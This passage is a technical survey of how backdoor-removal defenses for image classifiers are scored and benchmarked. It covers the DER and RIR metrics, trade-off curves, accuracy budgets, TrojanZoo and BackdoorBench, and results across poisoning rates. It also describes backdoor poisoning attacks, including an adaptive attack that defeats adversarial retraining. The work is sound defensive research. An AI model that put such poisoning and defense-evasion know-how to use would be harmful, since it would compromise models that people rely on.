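Wu and colleagues plotted attack success rate against accuracy on triggered images for many pairs of attacks and defenses. The share of triggered images given neither the attacker's label nor the correct one was smallest on CIFAR-10 and grew through GTSRB and CIFAR-100 to Tiny ImageNet. The number of classes increases in the same order, and they conclude that the correct label is harder to recover when there are more labels. Ordinary errors must account for part of the pattern, because their PreAct-ResNet18 trained on clean data is only 57.81% accurate on Tiny ImageNet, so a model with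 no trace of a backdoor would still get about 42% of the images wrong. But ordinary errors can't explain why the share is larger on GTSRB than on CIFAR-10, since clean accuracy is higher on GTSRB.

### Combining two changes in one score

Pang and colleagues describe the effect of a defense by two differences. The attack rate deduction is base ASR minus residual ASR. The clean accuracy drop is clean accuracy before the defense minus clean accuracy after it. They also use "clean accuracy drop" for attacks, where it means the clean accuracy of a clean model minus that of a backdoored one. If a clean network scores 94%, its backdoored copy 93.5% and the purified copy 91%, the drop is 0.5 points for the attack and 2.5 points for the defense.

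TrojanZoo also reports an area under the curve (AUC), but it measures attacks with no defense applied. TrojanZoo varies the share of triggered images in the training data and plots how the attack success rate (ASR) changes with the drop in clean accuracy. A smaller area means that the attacker can raise ASR a lot while losing little accuracy.

The defense effectiveness rate (DER) combines the two differences for a defense. Zhu and colleagues introduced it in their work on FT-SAM, and BackdoorBench adopted it:

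$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+\max(0,\,d_{\text{ASR}})-\max(0,\,d_{\text{acc}})}{2}$$

Here *d*<sub>ASR</sub> is the fall in ASR and *d*<sub>acc</sub> is the fall in clean accuracy, both as fractions. DER is 1 if ASR falls from 100% to zero with no loss of accuracy, and 0 if accuracy falls from 100% to zero while ASR stays the same. A defense that does nothing gets 0.5, so a score slightly above 0.5 is bad. Because of the two maximums, a rise in ASR or accuracy counts as no change.

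Wu and colleagues added the robust improvement rate (RIR), which replaces the fall in ASR with the gain in robust accuracy:

$$\text{RIR}=\frac{1+\max(0,\,g)-\max(0,\,d_{\text{acc}})}{2}$$

The gain *g* is robust accuracy after the defense minus robust accuracy before it.

### A damaged model can outrank a weak defense

Min and colleagues tested FST and other methods on Tiny ImageNet with a Swin Transformer, an image model pretrained on the larger ImageNet collection. The table shows their results for BadNets at a 5% poisoning rate and the DER calculated from those results. The last row is a hypothetical model that gives every image the same non-target class.

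| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | ASR (%) | DER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.17 | 100.00 | 0.500 |
| FST | 79.23 | 1.41 | 0.963 |
| FE-tuning | 71.19 | 0.00 | 0.930 |
| FT-init | 80.20 | 15.21 | 0.899 |
| FT+SAM | 81.17 | 81.93 | 0.570 |
| I-BAU | 76.33 | 80.45 | 0.554 |
| One class for every image (hypothetical) | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.577 |

For FST, ASR fell by 98.59 points and accuracy by 5.94:

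$$\text{DER}=\frac{1+0.9859-0.0594}{2}\approx 0.963$$

FE-tuning removed the backdoor completely but lost 13.98 points of accuracy, which gives (1 + 1 − 0.1398)/2 ≈ 0.930. The two scores look close, although the FE-tuning model is 8 points less accurate. I-BAU lost 8.84 points of accuracy and lowered ASR by only 19.55 points, for a score of 0.554.

The hypothetical model is useless because, with 200 equally sized classes, it is right only 0.5% of the time. But it never outputs the target class, so it receives the maximum score for removing the backdoor, and its DER is (1 + 1 − 0.8467)/2 ≈ 0.577. This is higher than the DER for I-BAU, FT+SAM or no defense at all.

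RIR works much better in this case. Base ASR was 100%, so robust accuracy started at zero. The one-class model raises it to about 0.5%, because one in 199 of the non-target images belongs to the class it always outputs. Its RIR is (1 + 0.005 − 0.8467)/2 ≈ 0.08. Min and colleagues don't report robust accuracy for I-BAU, but it must lie between zero and 19.55%, the share of triggered images not classified as the target class. I-BAU's RIR is therefore between 0.456 and 0.554, far above that of the one-class model.

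Less extreme versions of the problem appear in published results. When Zhu and colleagues tested ANP on Tiny ImageNet, it removed a WaNet backdoor but cut clean accuracy by almost half, from 57.81% to 30.34%. Its DER was still 0.845.

The second maximum in the formula causes a different distortion when the attack itself has lowered accuracy. Zhu and colleagues tested a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 at a 10% poisoning rate, which is enough to alter every image in the target class. That probably explains why the backdoored model had only 84.55% clean accuracy. FT-SAM raised accuracy to 90.72% and reduced ASR to 3.52%, for a DER of 0.982. ANP lowered accuracy to 82.55% and ASR to 0.18%, and scored higher, at 0.989. Most users would prefer a model that is 8 points more accurate to one with 3 points less ASR, but DER does not count FT-SAM's accuracy gain over the backdoored model.

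### Base ASR limits the score

A defense can't lower ASR by more than the base ASR, so

$$\text{DER}\le\frac{1+\text{base ASR}}{2}$$

A weak attack limits the DER a defense can get, because there is little ASR to remove. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Min and colleagues, WaNet at a 0.5% poisoning rate had a base ASR of only 16.56%, so even a perfect defense could get a DER of only 0.583. FST got 0.579 by reducing ASR to 0.78% with no loss of accuracy. FT+SAM got almost the same DER on Tiny ImageNet, 0.570, even though the backdoor still worked 82% of the time.

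The table shows how FST did against WaNet as the poisoning rate fell.

| Poisoning rate | Base ASR (%) | Residual ASR (%) | DER | Highest possible DER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 96.18 | 0.26 | 0.980 | 0.981 |
| 1% | 70.13 | 0.51 | 0.848 | 0.851 |
| 0.5% | 16.56 | 0.78 | 0.579 | 0.583 |

FST kept residual ASR below 1% throughout, but DER alone makes it seem to fail at low poisoning rates, because the attack was weaker there and left less to remove. Even a perfect defense would average only 0.805 over these three cases, and that average would change with the benchmark's mix of poisoning rates. Averages over attacks have the same problem. Zhu and colleagues report an average DER of 0.922 for FT-SAM on Tiny ImageNet, where the highest possible average was 0.948 because one of the eight attacks had a base ASR of 27.81%.

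One remedy is to leave out attacks that barely work. On CIFAR-100, Min and colleagues reported only attacks with a base ASR of at least 25%. A simpler remedy is to report residual ASR and clean accuracy for each attack and to compare DER only between defenses applied to the same backdoored model.

### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

DER gives the same weight to a point of ASR as to a point of clean accuracy. A score with different weights would still fix their relative importance, whereas a trade-off curve lets readers decide how much clean accuracy they would give up for a lower ASR. Researchers have also proposed other scores, including MADS for comparisons across datasets.

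To draw a trade-off curve, a researcher takes a backdoored model and chooses one setting that controls the strength of purification, such as the penalty weight *α* in FST or the pruning threshold in ANP. They purify a fresh copy of the model at each of several values and plot clean accuracy against residual ASR for every copy. Everything else stays fixed, including the tuning set and the number of epochs. Repeating the sweep with different random seeds shows how much the points vary by chance.

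The curve shows how ASR and accuracy change as a defense gets stronger. When Min and colleagues raised *α* from 0 to 0.1 on CIFAR-10, ASR quickly dropped below 5%. Larger values kept it below 4% and lowered accuracy by less than 1.5 points, so the exact choice hardly mattered. An early pruning defense, from *Defending against Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks* (2020), gave a less favorable curve. It removes more neurons at lower thresholds. A threshold of 7 reduced ASR from 81.61% to 48.42%, with a 1.7% loss in accuracy. A threshold of 6 reduced ASR only a little further, to 42.99%, with a larger loss in accuracy.

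Changing the tuning set during a sweep can make the results hard to interpret. *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) includes a BadNets test with different amounts of clean data. With 1% of the data, the purified model had 91.55% accuracy and an ASR of 3.53%. With 10%, accuracy rose to 92.57% and ASR to 14.18%, while DER fell from 0.971 to 0.923. The extra data may have moved the model to a point of weaker purification on the trade-off curve rather than made the method worse. A sweep at each data size would show which happened.

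A reader can compare several methods by finding the Pareto frontier, the set of results that no other result dominates. One result dominates another if it is at least as good on both clean accuracy and ASR and better on at least one. In the Tiny ImageNet table, FST dominates I-BAU because it has higher accuracy and lower ASR. FE-tuning dominates the one-class model because both have zero ASR and FE-tuning is far more accurate. The frontier therefore excludes this useless model, which ranked above two real defenses on DER.

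The other four defenses and the undefended model are all on the frontier. FT+SAM is there only because it has the highest accuracy of the defenses, despite its 82% ASR. A method on the frontier has a combination of accuracy and ASR that no other method beats, but that combination may still be unacceptable.

A scatter plot with one point per defense, like those in BackdoorBench, shows each defense at a single setting rather than its full trade-off curve. A dominated point may therefore belong to a good defense that was run at too weak or too strong a setting.

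### Comparing defenses at a fixed accuracy budget

An accuracy budget is the largest loss of clean accuracy that a user will accept. For each defense, the benchmark reports the lowest residual ASR among the settings that stay within the budget. It can then rank the defenses by that figure alone.

The best method depends heavily on how much clean accuracy the user can lose. In the published results for BadNets on Tiny ImageNet, the best option for a user who can lose 4 points is FT+SAM, which leaves ASR at 82%. With a 5-point loss, FT-init brings ASR down to 15.21%. With a 6-point loss, FST brings it down to 1.41%. FE-tuning brings it to zero, but only if the user can lose 14 points. This comparison is rough because it uses one setting per method. FST with a smaller *α* might have stayed within the 5-point limit and beaten FT-init.

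Full curves can also cross. The next table illustrates this with invented numbers for a model that has 94% clean accuracy and 100% ASR before any defense.

| Setting (invented numbers) | Defense A: accuracy (%) | Defense A: ASR (%) | Defense B: accuracy (%) | Defense B: ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 93.5 | 60 | 93 | 90 |
| Medium | 92.5 | 20 | 92 | 50 |
| Strong | 90 | 15 | 90 | 5 |

If accuracy can drop by at most 2 points, it must stay at 92% or above. Both defenses can then use the medium setting, where A is better, with an ASR of 20% against B's 50%. If accuracy can drop by 4 points, both can use the strong setting, where B is better, with 5% against A's 15%. A benchmark that reported each method only at its highest DER would show just the strong settings (0.905 for A and 0.955 for B), so B would look like the better choice even for users who can't accept a 4-point drop.

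Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*, tested defenses on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, against an attack that can send an image to any class the attacker chooses. They stopped any defense that reduced clean accuracy by more than 2%. With 2,000 poisoned images, the attack had a base ASR of 80.1%, and fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse and NAD all left it between 70% and 74%. The limit severely restricted Fine-Pruning. The pruning rate from earlier work reduced accuracy too much, so they lowered it to 0.1%, the highest rate the limit allowed. They found that defenses became more effective in proportion to the accuracy they were allowed to lose, except for methods such as Neural Cleanse that lose little accuracy anyway. These defenses are therefore weak under a 2% limit, but a looser limit would have given lower ASRs.

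A budget can also be a minimum accuracy. When Min and colleagues studied plain fine-tuning and linear probing, they tuned the settings to keep clean accuracy at about 92% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on GTSRB. This makes results within a dataset easier to compare, but the permitted loss varies with the backdoored model's accuracy before purification.

### Choosing a setting without seeing ASR

A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure both attack success rate and clean accuracy, but a defender lacks the trigger and has to choose a purification setting from clean accuracy alone. A reasonable rule is to decide in advance how much clean accuracy can be lost, then use the strongest setting that stays within that limit on trusted images held out from tuning.

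This rule has costs that a curve doesn't show. It uses up most of the budget even if a gentler setting would have removed the backdoor, or if there was never a backdoor to remove. Small held-out sets also make the budget hard to enforce. With 500 images and an accuracy near 93%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.93\times 0.07}{500}}\approx 0.011$$

or 1.1 percentage points. Testing the model before and after purification on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the loss, but a budget of 1 point remains difficult to check. And staying within the budget reveals nothing about the backdoor: in the invented example, a user with a 2-point budget would end up with an ASR of 20% or 50%, depending on the method, and could not tell which.

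*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) gives a procedure of this kind for OrthoPurify, a method for models that process images and text. The method's main setting is a subspace dimension *k*. If *k* is too small, part of the backdoor may remain. The defender starts at *k* = 10, checks performance on held-out clean data, and lowers *k* only if performance has dropped noticeably. No step requires triggered data, but the recommended defaults draw on experiments with known attacks. For example, the angle threshold of 50° lies in the middle of a range where ASR stayed at zero in those experiments.

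A defender can also plant a second backdoor and measure its ASR. *CSO-LLM* (2026) does this to tune a backdoor detector for language models. The defender copies the suspect model, trains some copies on clean data and others with a known trigger, and picks the detector settings that best tell the two groups apart. To tune purification the same way, the defender would vary its strength on a copy with a planted trigger and measure that trigger's ASR at each setting. The chosen setting would suit the attacker's backdoor only if the two backdoors are about equally hard to remove.

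Many published curves and tables rely on more knowledge than any of these procedures provide. *Mitigating Backdoors within Deep Neural Networks in Data-limited Configuration* (2023) plots accuracy and ASR for a pruning defense over a range of thresholds and marks the best threshold for each attack. The best threshold differs between attacks, and one that is too high can leave the poisoned model unchanged. The 2025 paper on latent representations uses a separate strength setting for each dataset, 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 2.0 for GTSRB, chosen after looking at ASR.

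If researchers tune a setting on the same attack they then test, the result shows what the method could achieve if the defender knew the best setting for that attack. A defender who has to use one setting for every attack will do as well only if that setting is best for all of them. Pruning methods, which Wu and colleagues found very sensitive to their settings, probably gain the most from this tuning. Tuning can also change the ranking, since a method with a flat curve, like FST in the *α* sweep, loses little when the defender chooses a poor setting.

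It is fairer to choose the settings on one group of attacks and report results on another. Schneider and colleagues came close to this when they tested defenses against their own attack using settings that earlier work had optimized for removing BadNets. They then retuned fine-tuning and Fine-Pruning for the new attack and found no significant improvement, so a lack of attack-specific settings doesn't explain why the defenses failed in this case.

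## What TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench test

Defense papers use different attacks, networks and settings, so readers can't safely compare residual ASRs across papers. TrojanZoo and BackdoorBench are toolkits that run many attacks and defenses on image classifiers under common conditions. Many of these defenses don't change the model's weights or need the poisoned training data, so only some are purification methods.

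| | TrojanZoo (2022) | BackdoorBench (2022) | BackdoorBench (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 8 | 8 | 20 implemented, 12 evaluated |
| Defenses | 14 implemented, 12 evaluated | 9 | 32 implemented, 16 evaluated |
| Networks | ResNet18, DenseNet121, VGG13 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG-19, EfficientNet-B3, MobileNetV3-Large, DenseNet-161 | PreAct-ResNet18, VGG19-BN, ConvNeXt-tiny, ViT-B/16 |
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, 10 classes of ImageNet, 20 classes of the face collection VGGFace2 | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet | Same four |
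| Poisoning rates | 1% by default | 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5%, 10% | Same five |
| Tuning set | 10% of the data for Neural Cleanse | 5% of the training data | 5% of the training data |

### TrojanZoo

TrojanZoo (Pang et al.) assumes that the attacker publishes a backdoored checkpoint and the victim reuses its feature extractor. Its eight attacks overlap little with BackdoorBench's. Two of them, Latent Backdoor and Input-Model Co-optimization (IMC), are unusually hard to remove. Latent Backdoor ties the trigger to the internal features of the target class, so the backdoor survives later fine-tuning. IMC optimizes the trigger and the weights together.

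Of the 14 defenses, three alter incoming images, four filter them, and five inspect a model for signs of a backdoor. Only Fine-Pruning and adversarial retraining change the model's weights. Adversarial retraining trains the model on images with small perturbations computed to mislead it, on the theory that a trigger is also a misleading perturbation. Pang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse only as an inspection defense. They scored how well it flagged backdoored models and reconstructed their triggers but did not run its repair step, so TrojanZoo gives no residual ASR for it.

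For each setting, they made 10 backdoored models and tested each one on 100 pairs of clean and triggered images. The table shows how the two weight-changing defenses performed against five of the attacks on CIFAR-10. Residual ASR is calculated from the published reductions.

| Attack | Base ASR (%) | Fine-Pruning: residual ASR (%) | Fine-Pruning: accuracy change (points) | Adversarial retraining: residual ASR (%) | Adversarial retraining: accuracy change (points) |
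|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.3 | 10.4 | −0.2 | 10.1 | −11.1 |
| TrojanNN | 99.9 | 13.4 | 0.0 | 10.3 | −10.4 |
| Targeted Backdoor | 96.7 | 58.7 | 0.0 | 10.5 | −10.4 |
| Latent Backdoor | 100.0 | 72.4 | −0.2 | 9.9 | −10.9 |
| IMC | 100.0 | 73.1 | −0.4 | 10.3 | −11.4 |

A residual ASR of 10% here means the backdoor is gone. Elsewhere, Pang and colleagues say attacks on ten-class data do not work at all when ASR is close to 10%. The likely reason is that their formula counts every triggered image, including the tenth that already belongs to the target class.

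Across all eight attacks, Fine-Pruning changed clean accuracy by between −0.4 and +0.3 points, and adversarial retraining lowered it by 10.4 to 11.4. Adversarial retraining also lowered accuracy by 11.1 points on a clean model, so a user would lose about as much accuracy whether or not the checkpoint had a backdoor. Pang and colleagues conclude that sanitizing a model significantly reduces its accuracy, but their results support this only for adversarial retraining.

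The better method depends on the attack. Fine-Pruning has a higher DER than adversarial retraining against BadNets (0.91 compared with 0.86) but a lower one against Latent Backdoor (0.64 compared with 0.90). Pang and colleagues say Fine-Pruning is weak against Latent Backdoor and IMC because these attacks optimize over all of a network's neurons, which leaves no small group of rarely used neurons to prune. Fine-Pruning is faster, taking about 35 minutes per model compared with 4.7 hours for adversarial retraining.

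Another of their experiments is relevant to purification, although they present it as a test of whether backdoors transfer to a user's task. They took backdoored CIFAR-10 models and trained them further on the same dataset, using either linear probing or plain fine-tuning. Linear probing left ASR almost unchanged for all five attacks. Fine-tuning the whole network cut ASR from 72.4% to 30.4% for BadNets and from 91.5% to 27.1% for TrojanNN, but ASR was still 95.3% for Latent Backdoor and 88.7% for IMC. These results don't include clean accuracy after tuning, so they can't be placed on a trade-off curve.

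The ten repetitions show how much a defense's result can vary. For Fine-Pruning, the standard deviation of the fall in ASR was 1.8 points with BadNets and 9.3 with an attack that trains the model to represent triggered images internally much like clean ones. A difference of a few points between two defenses, each run once, could easily be due to chance.

TrojanZoo's "ImageNet" is a subset with 10 of the usual 1,000 classes, at a resolution of 224 × 224 pixels. Results on it can show how a method handles images larger than CIFAR-10's, but not how it handles a large number of classes.

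As of November 2025, TrojanZoo was available as two Python packages, one for general tools and one for image classification. Its README gives example scripts for training a model, attacking it and running a defense. The code requires Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0 or later, so the maintainers have updated it since the 2022 experiments.

### BackdoorBench's two grids

Wu and colleagues built their first grid in 2022 from eight attacks: BadNets, Blended, LC, SIG, SSBA, WaNet, a low-frequency trigger (LF) and Input-aware, which generates a different trigger for each image. They crossed these attacks with nine defenses, five poisoning rates, four datasets and five networks. The total of 8,000 pairs counts "no defense" as a tenth option:

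$$8\times(9+1)\times5\times4\times5=8{,}000$$

Without the undefended models, 7,200 pairs remain. Only five of the nine defenses are purification methods: plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse and ANP. The other four look for poisoned examples in the training data or change how the model trains. The purification methods therefore account for 4,000 pairs, half of the advertised 8,000.

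Some of these pairs are poor tests because the networks were weak. Wu and colleagues trained every network from scratch without augmentation or other refinements, to keep conditions equal. On CIFAR-10, PreAct-ResNet18 reached 93.90% clean accuracy, but MobileNetV3-Large reached 84.44% and EfficientNet-B3 only 64.69%. BadNets, LC, SSBA and WaNet failed to plant a backdoor in EfficientNet-B3 at a 5% poisoning rate, so the defenses had little or nothing to remove.

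For the 2024 version, Wu and colleagues replaced most of these networks. They kept PreAct-ResNet18, used a VGG-19 with batch normalization, and added two newer designs, ConvNeXt-tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They evaluated 12 attacks and 16 defenses and reported 11,492 pairs.

A complete grid would have 12 × 16 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 15,360 pairs, 3,868 more than Wu and colleagues report. Some of these combinations are impossible. Each class makes up 1% of the CIFAR-100 training set and 0.5% of Tiny ImageNet's, so a clean-label attack such as SIG or LC has too few images to poison at the higher rates. ANP and two other pruning defenses rely on batch-normalization layers, which ConvNeXt-tiny and ViT-B/16 lack. If Wu and colleagues left out these combinations, that would account for about 2,000 of the missing pairs.

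The larger grid also mixes purification with other kinds of defense. Wu and colleagues discuss 15 defenses by name in their analysis. Eight are purification methods: the five from 2022 plus I-BAU, CLP, and BNP, which prunes neurons with unusual activation patterns. The other seven need the poisoned training set.

The same percentage can give different numbers of images per class on different datasets. On CIFAR-10, the five poisoning rates correspond to 50, 250, 500, 2,500 and 5,000 altered images. A 5% tuning set contains 250 images per class on CIFAR-10 but only 25 on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet. When a method does worse on these two datasets, it also has more classes to preserve and a tenth as many clean examples of each.

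### Protocol, leaderboard and model zoo

BackdoorBench runs each experiment in two steps. An attack script trains the model and saves it in a folder with the poisoned training and test data, and a defense script then loads this folder. Several defenses can therefore start from the same backdoored model, with the same base ASR and clean accuracy, which makes their DERs comparable. The same code computes the scores for every method.

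BackdoorBench publishes results for all evaluated attack-defense pairs on a leaderboard. In its "model zoo", users can choose a dataset, network, attack, defense and poisoning rate, then download the matching data and checkpoint. Researchers can use these files to reproduce a leaderboard result or test a new purification method on existing backdoored models. According to its website, the project will supply the code, settings and trained models behind every result.

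Wu and colleagues published a journal version of BackdoorBench in August 2025 with the same 11,492 pairs and more analysis tools. In November 2025, the README still linked to the leaderboard. The maintainers wrote there that they had shared the backdoored models again because the earlier link no longer worked. The license allows only noncommercial use.

The paper lists 20 attacks and 32 defenses, while the README lists 16 and 28. The README omits the attacks Adaptive-Blend, TaCT, BELT and Marksman. At least Adaptive-Blend and BELT matter for testing defenses, because they were designed to get past existing ones. FST and BTI-DBF appear in neither list of defenses, so the top method on the leaderboard has not necessarily beaten them.

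### Pooled results at a 5% poisoning rate

Wu and colleagues summarize both grids with scatter plots for PreAct-ResNet18 at a 5% poisoning rate. Each point shows one defense against one attack, with clean accuracy on the vertical axis and ASR on the horizontal. They conclude that most defenses reduce the backdoor effect without losing much accuracy, because most points lie at nearly the same height as the undefended model.

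The height of a point shows only clean accuracy, so this pattern is good evidence that most defenses lower clean accuracy only slightly, but not evidence of how far ASR fell. In the same 2022 paper, Wu and colleagues compare networks on CIFAR-10, also at 5% poisoning, and write that most defenses other than ANP failed to remove the backdoors from PreAct-ResNet18 and VGG-19. Both findings can be true if most defenses lowered ASR only partly, or only for some attacks.

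Which method looks best also depends on the network. Plain fine-tuning did very well on MobileNetV3-Large, possibly because the network's low accuracy left it more to learn from clean images. On DenseNet-161, Neural Cleanse and ANP removed the backdoor in most cases. ANP was less effective against the SIG attack on EfficientNet-B3.

Defenses that stop the attack often fail to restore the correct label on datasets with many classes, as the plots of robust accuracy showed. Most defenses have a high DER against BadNets and a lower one against Blended, and most have a lower DER on Tiny ImageNet than on the three datasets with fewer classes.

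### How much the settings matter

Wu and colleagues also varied one important setting of each defense on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. They used the BadNets and Blended attacks at a 5% poisoning rate.

The setting had little effect on I-BAU or on ABL, a defense that isolates suspicious training examples and then makes the model unlearn them. NAD was much more sensitive. A large distillation weight severely reduced its clean accuracy, and a small one did not lower ASR against Blended. The pruning methods ANP, CLP and EP were also highly sensitive, and both their ASR and clean accuracy changed substantially.

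In the 2022 grid, Wu and colleagues fixed ANP's pruning threshold at 0.2, the value its inventors suggested. Min and colleagues tried thresholds of 0.4 to 0.9, which remove more neurons. Two papers can therefore report very different results for ANP even if neither contains a mistake.

The sweeps cover only two attacks. Both use the same trigger on every image, as I-BAU assumes, so its stability in these tests may not extend to WaNet or SSBA.

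The strength of an attack also depends on its settings. Wu and colleagues varied the visibility of LC's trigger from 0.1 to 1, and ASR fell significantly when visibility was below 0.2. WaNet worked well only when the grid that defines its warp was large enough, and its other setting had little effect with smaller grids. Benchmark designers therefore influence defense scores when they configure the attacks, because a weak trigger lowers base ASR, which lowers the highest possible DER.

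### Other toolkits and hidden models

In *Backdoor Pony*, Mercier, Smolin and colleagues (2023) compared their toolkit with five others. The table gives their counts, which predate BackdoorBench's expansion. The last column covers only the defenses that can repair a trained model's weights.

| Toolkit | Data | Attacks | Defenses | Methods that can repair weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BackdoorBox | Images | 12 | 7 | Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, mode connectivity repair |
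| Backdoor Toolbox | Images | 13 | 10 | Fine-Pruning, Neural Cleanse |
| OpenBackdoor | Text | 12 | 4 | None |
| TrojanZoo | Images | 8 | 14 | Fine-Pruning, adversarial retraining |
| BackdoorBench | Images | 8 | 9 | Fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD, Neural Cleanse, ANP |
| Backdoor Pony | Images, text, audio, graphs | 6 | 5 | I-BAU |

Mode connectivity repair looks for clean weights along a path between two trained models. OpenBackdoor's four defenses all work on text inputs or training data, so the toolkit does not test purification.

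BackdoorBench had the widest choice of purification methods even then. BackdoorBox and Backdoor Toolbox are more useful as sources of attacks. Backdoor Toolbox, for example, already included the Adaptive-Blend family of attacks and TaCT. Backdoor Pony runs in a web browser and can try every combination of the settings a user enters, which makes it easy to produce points for a trade-off curve.

The choice of attacks in a small toolkit can hide differences between defenses. Mercier and colleagues left out Blended because it performs very similarly to BadNets. That may be true before any defense is applied, but in BackdoorBench most defenses work much better against BadNets than against Blended.

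More recent benchmarks have moved beyond classifiers. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers image-generating diffusion models, and *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers language models.

A contest can keep its attacks secret so that entrants can't adjust a defense until the ASR looks good. In 2022, Pang and colleagues described one such platform, TrojAI, which then had more than 10,000 backdoored models for images and text. It mainly scored entrants on how accurately they detected which models had a backdoor, not on how well they removed it. The secrecy also prevents outsiders from telling which attack defeated which defense.

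### What a large grid leaves out

A grid helps expose methods that work only in the conditions their inventors chose, but the number of pairs can make the results look more precise than they are. The 2024 design has at most 12 × 5 × 4 × 4 = 960 backdoored models and tests up to 16 defenses on each. If an attack happens to work badly in one training run, all the results for that model are affected. Wu and colleagues note that ASR often varies a lot between runs because the poisoned images are picked at random, and they found that the choice of images mattered most at low poisoning rates. In 2022 they repeated their tests across poisoning rates several times and saw similar trends, which supports the overall patterns more than the exact score in any one cell.

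A common protocol also does not ensure that every defense is tuned with equal care. A method whose published settings suit CIFAR-10 has an advantage there, and a pruning method with a poor threshold can look ineffective. Wu's group also developed several of the defenses in the toolkit, including FT-SAM, and presumably knows more about configuring them than about configuring other groups' defenses. A benchmark could equalize the effort by giving each method the same number of trial settings.

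The test trigger is usually the one used in training, but an attacker can change it. Wu and colleagues trained backdoors with one trigger and tested them with others. With Blended and SIG, making the trigger stronger at test time generally raised ASR if the training trigger was strong enough for the network to learn. With BadNets on CIFAR-10, a backdoor trained with a patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. These experiments used undefended models, so they don't show whether a purified model that resists the original trigger would also resist a stronger one.

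The most serious omission is an attacker who knows the defense. BackdoorBench's attacks don't adapt to the purification method they face. Pang and colleagues tested such an attacker in TrojanZoo by adapting IMC to four defenses, and the adapted attack did significantly better than ordinary IMC against all of them. For adversarial retraining, they built adversarial training into the attack, so the published model was already robust to small perturbations and still had its backdoor. Retraining it in the same way then had little effect on the backdoor. Adversarial retraining had reduced ordinary IMC to the level of a failed attack, so a benchmark limited to fixed attacks would have rated the defense far too highly.

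## Experiments that vary the poisoning rate

Poisoning more of the training data usually raises the base ASR, but it can also make the backdoor easier to remove. On CIFAR-10, simple purification methods that fail when the attacker has poisoned 1% of the images succeed at 10%. The poisoning rate can change which method looks best, so a benchmark run at only one rate can be misleading.

### ASR after defense, from 0.1% to 10%

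Wu and colleagues plotted ASR against the poisoning rate for each defense on CIFAR-10 with PreAct-ResNet18. Without a defense, ASR rose with the rate in most cases. After plain fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, NAD or Neural Cleanse, ASR rose at first and then fell sharply.

The rise makes sense because a higher poisoning rate strengthens the attack, so more of it survives the defense. At a rate of 0.1%, only 50 of the 50,000 training images carry the trigger, and the weak attack leaves little ASR for a defense to remove. The fall is surprising because the undefended backdoor still works well at 10%.

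Defenses that search the training data for poisoned examples mostly got worse as the rate increased. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of poisoned examples they miss. In a training set of 50,000 images, a filter that catches 95% of the poisoned ones would miss 25 at a 1% rate and 250 at 10%. CLP, which prunes channels without using any data, also got worse. Wu and colleagues suggest that a higher rate involves more neurons in the backdoor, which makes it harder to prune them all without losing accuracy.

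ANP and I-BAU did fairly well at all five poisoning rates against all but a few attacks. ABL, which isolates suspicious training examples and then unlearns them, did better against the clean-label attack LC as the rate rose. It isolated 500 images in each test, of which none were poisoned at the 5% rate and all were poisoned at 10%.

### Linear probing and fine-tuning at low rates

Min and colleagues similarly varied the poisoning rate from 0.5% to 20%, using ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They tested the BadNets, Blended, SSBA and LC attacks, and tried three learning rates each for linear probing and plain fine-tuning. The poisoning rate for LC only goes up to 10% because the attack can poison only the 5,000 images of the target class.

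Both methods worked at poisoning rates of 10% and above for the three dirty-label attacks, and at 5% for LC. At these rates, linear probing brought the attack success rate below 5% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. At lower rates, both methods generally failed.

| Attack | Poisoning rate | Base ASR (%) | ASR after linear probing (%) | ASR after fine-tuning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
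| BadNets | 1% | 100 | 100 | 99.83 |
| BadNets | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.07 |
| Blended | 1% | 98.12 | 98.98 | 82.36 |
| Blended | 0.5% | 92.46 | 93.72 | 75.99 |
| SSBA | 1% | 79.54 | 82.39 | 30.16 |
| SSBA | 0.5% | 50.20 | 51.67 | 12.69 |
| LC | 1% | 99.16 | 99.98 | 94.83 |
| LC | 0.5% | 100 | 100 | 99.96 |

Linear probing did not lower ASR in any of these cases, and raised it slightly in five. Fine-tuning seems to do better against SSBA, but partly because SSBA is a weak attack at these rates. Min and colleagues found the same general pattern with ResNet-50 and DenseNet-161, and on GTSRB.

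The poisoning rate at which a backdoor becomes easy to remove depends on the setup. Fine-tuning removed LC at 5% in this sweep, while Wu and colleagues found that it had much less effect on LC at 5% than at 10%. The two groups used different networks and training settings.

FST was much less sensitive to the poisoning rate. When Min and colleagues ran it at its usual settings on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the remaining ASR was at most 3.33% at every rate from 0.5% to 30%. With VGG19-BN, however, the remaining ASR averaged 6.18% and varied widely between attacks.

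### How the ranking changes

The clearest reversal in their CIFAR-10 results involves LC. The next table gives each model's clean accuracy, then its ASR. NGF (natural gradient fine-tuning) is another defense that fine-tunes on clean images.

| Method | 5% poisoning: accuracy / ASR (%) | 1% poisoning: accuracy / ASR (%) | 0.5% poisoning: accuracy / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 94.45 / 99.97 | 94.33 / 99.16 | 94.89 / 100 |
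| ANP | 88.48 / 4.77 | 87.97 / 4.18 | 92.45 / 98.17 |
| FT+SAM | 92.07 / 19.34 | 92.00 / 27.88 | 92.39 / 84.37 |
| NGF | 91.27 / 25.02 | 91.57 / 59.08 | 91.07 / 51.96 |
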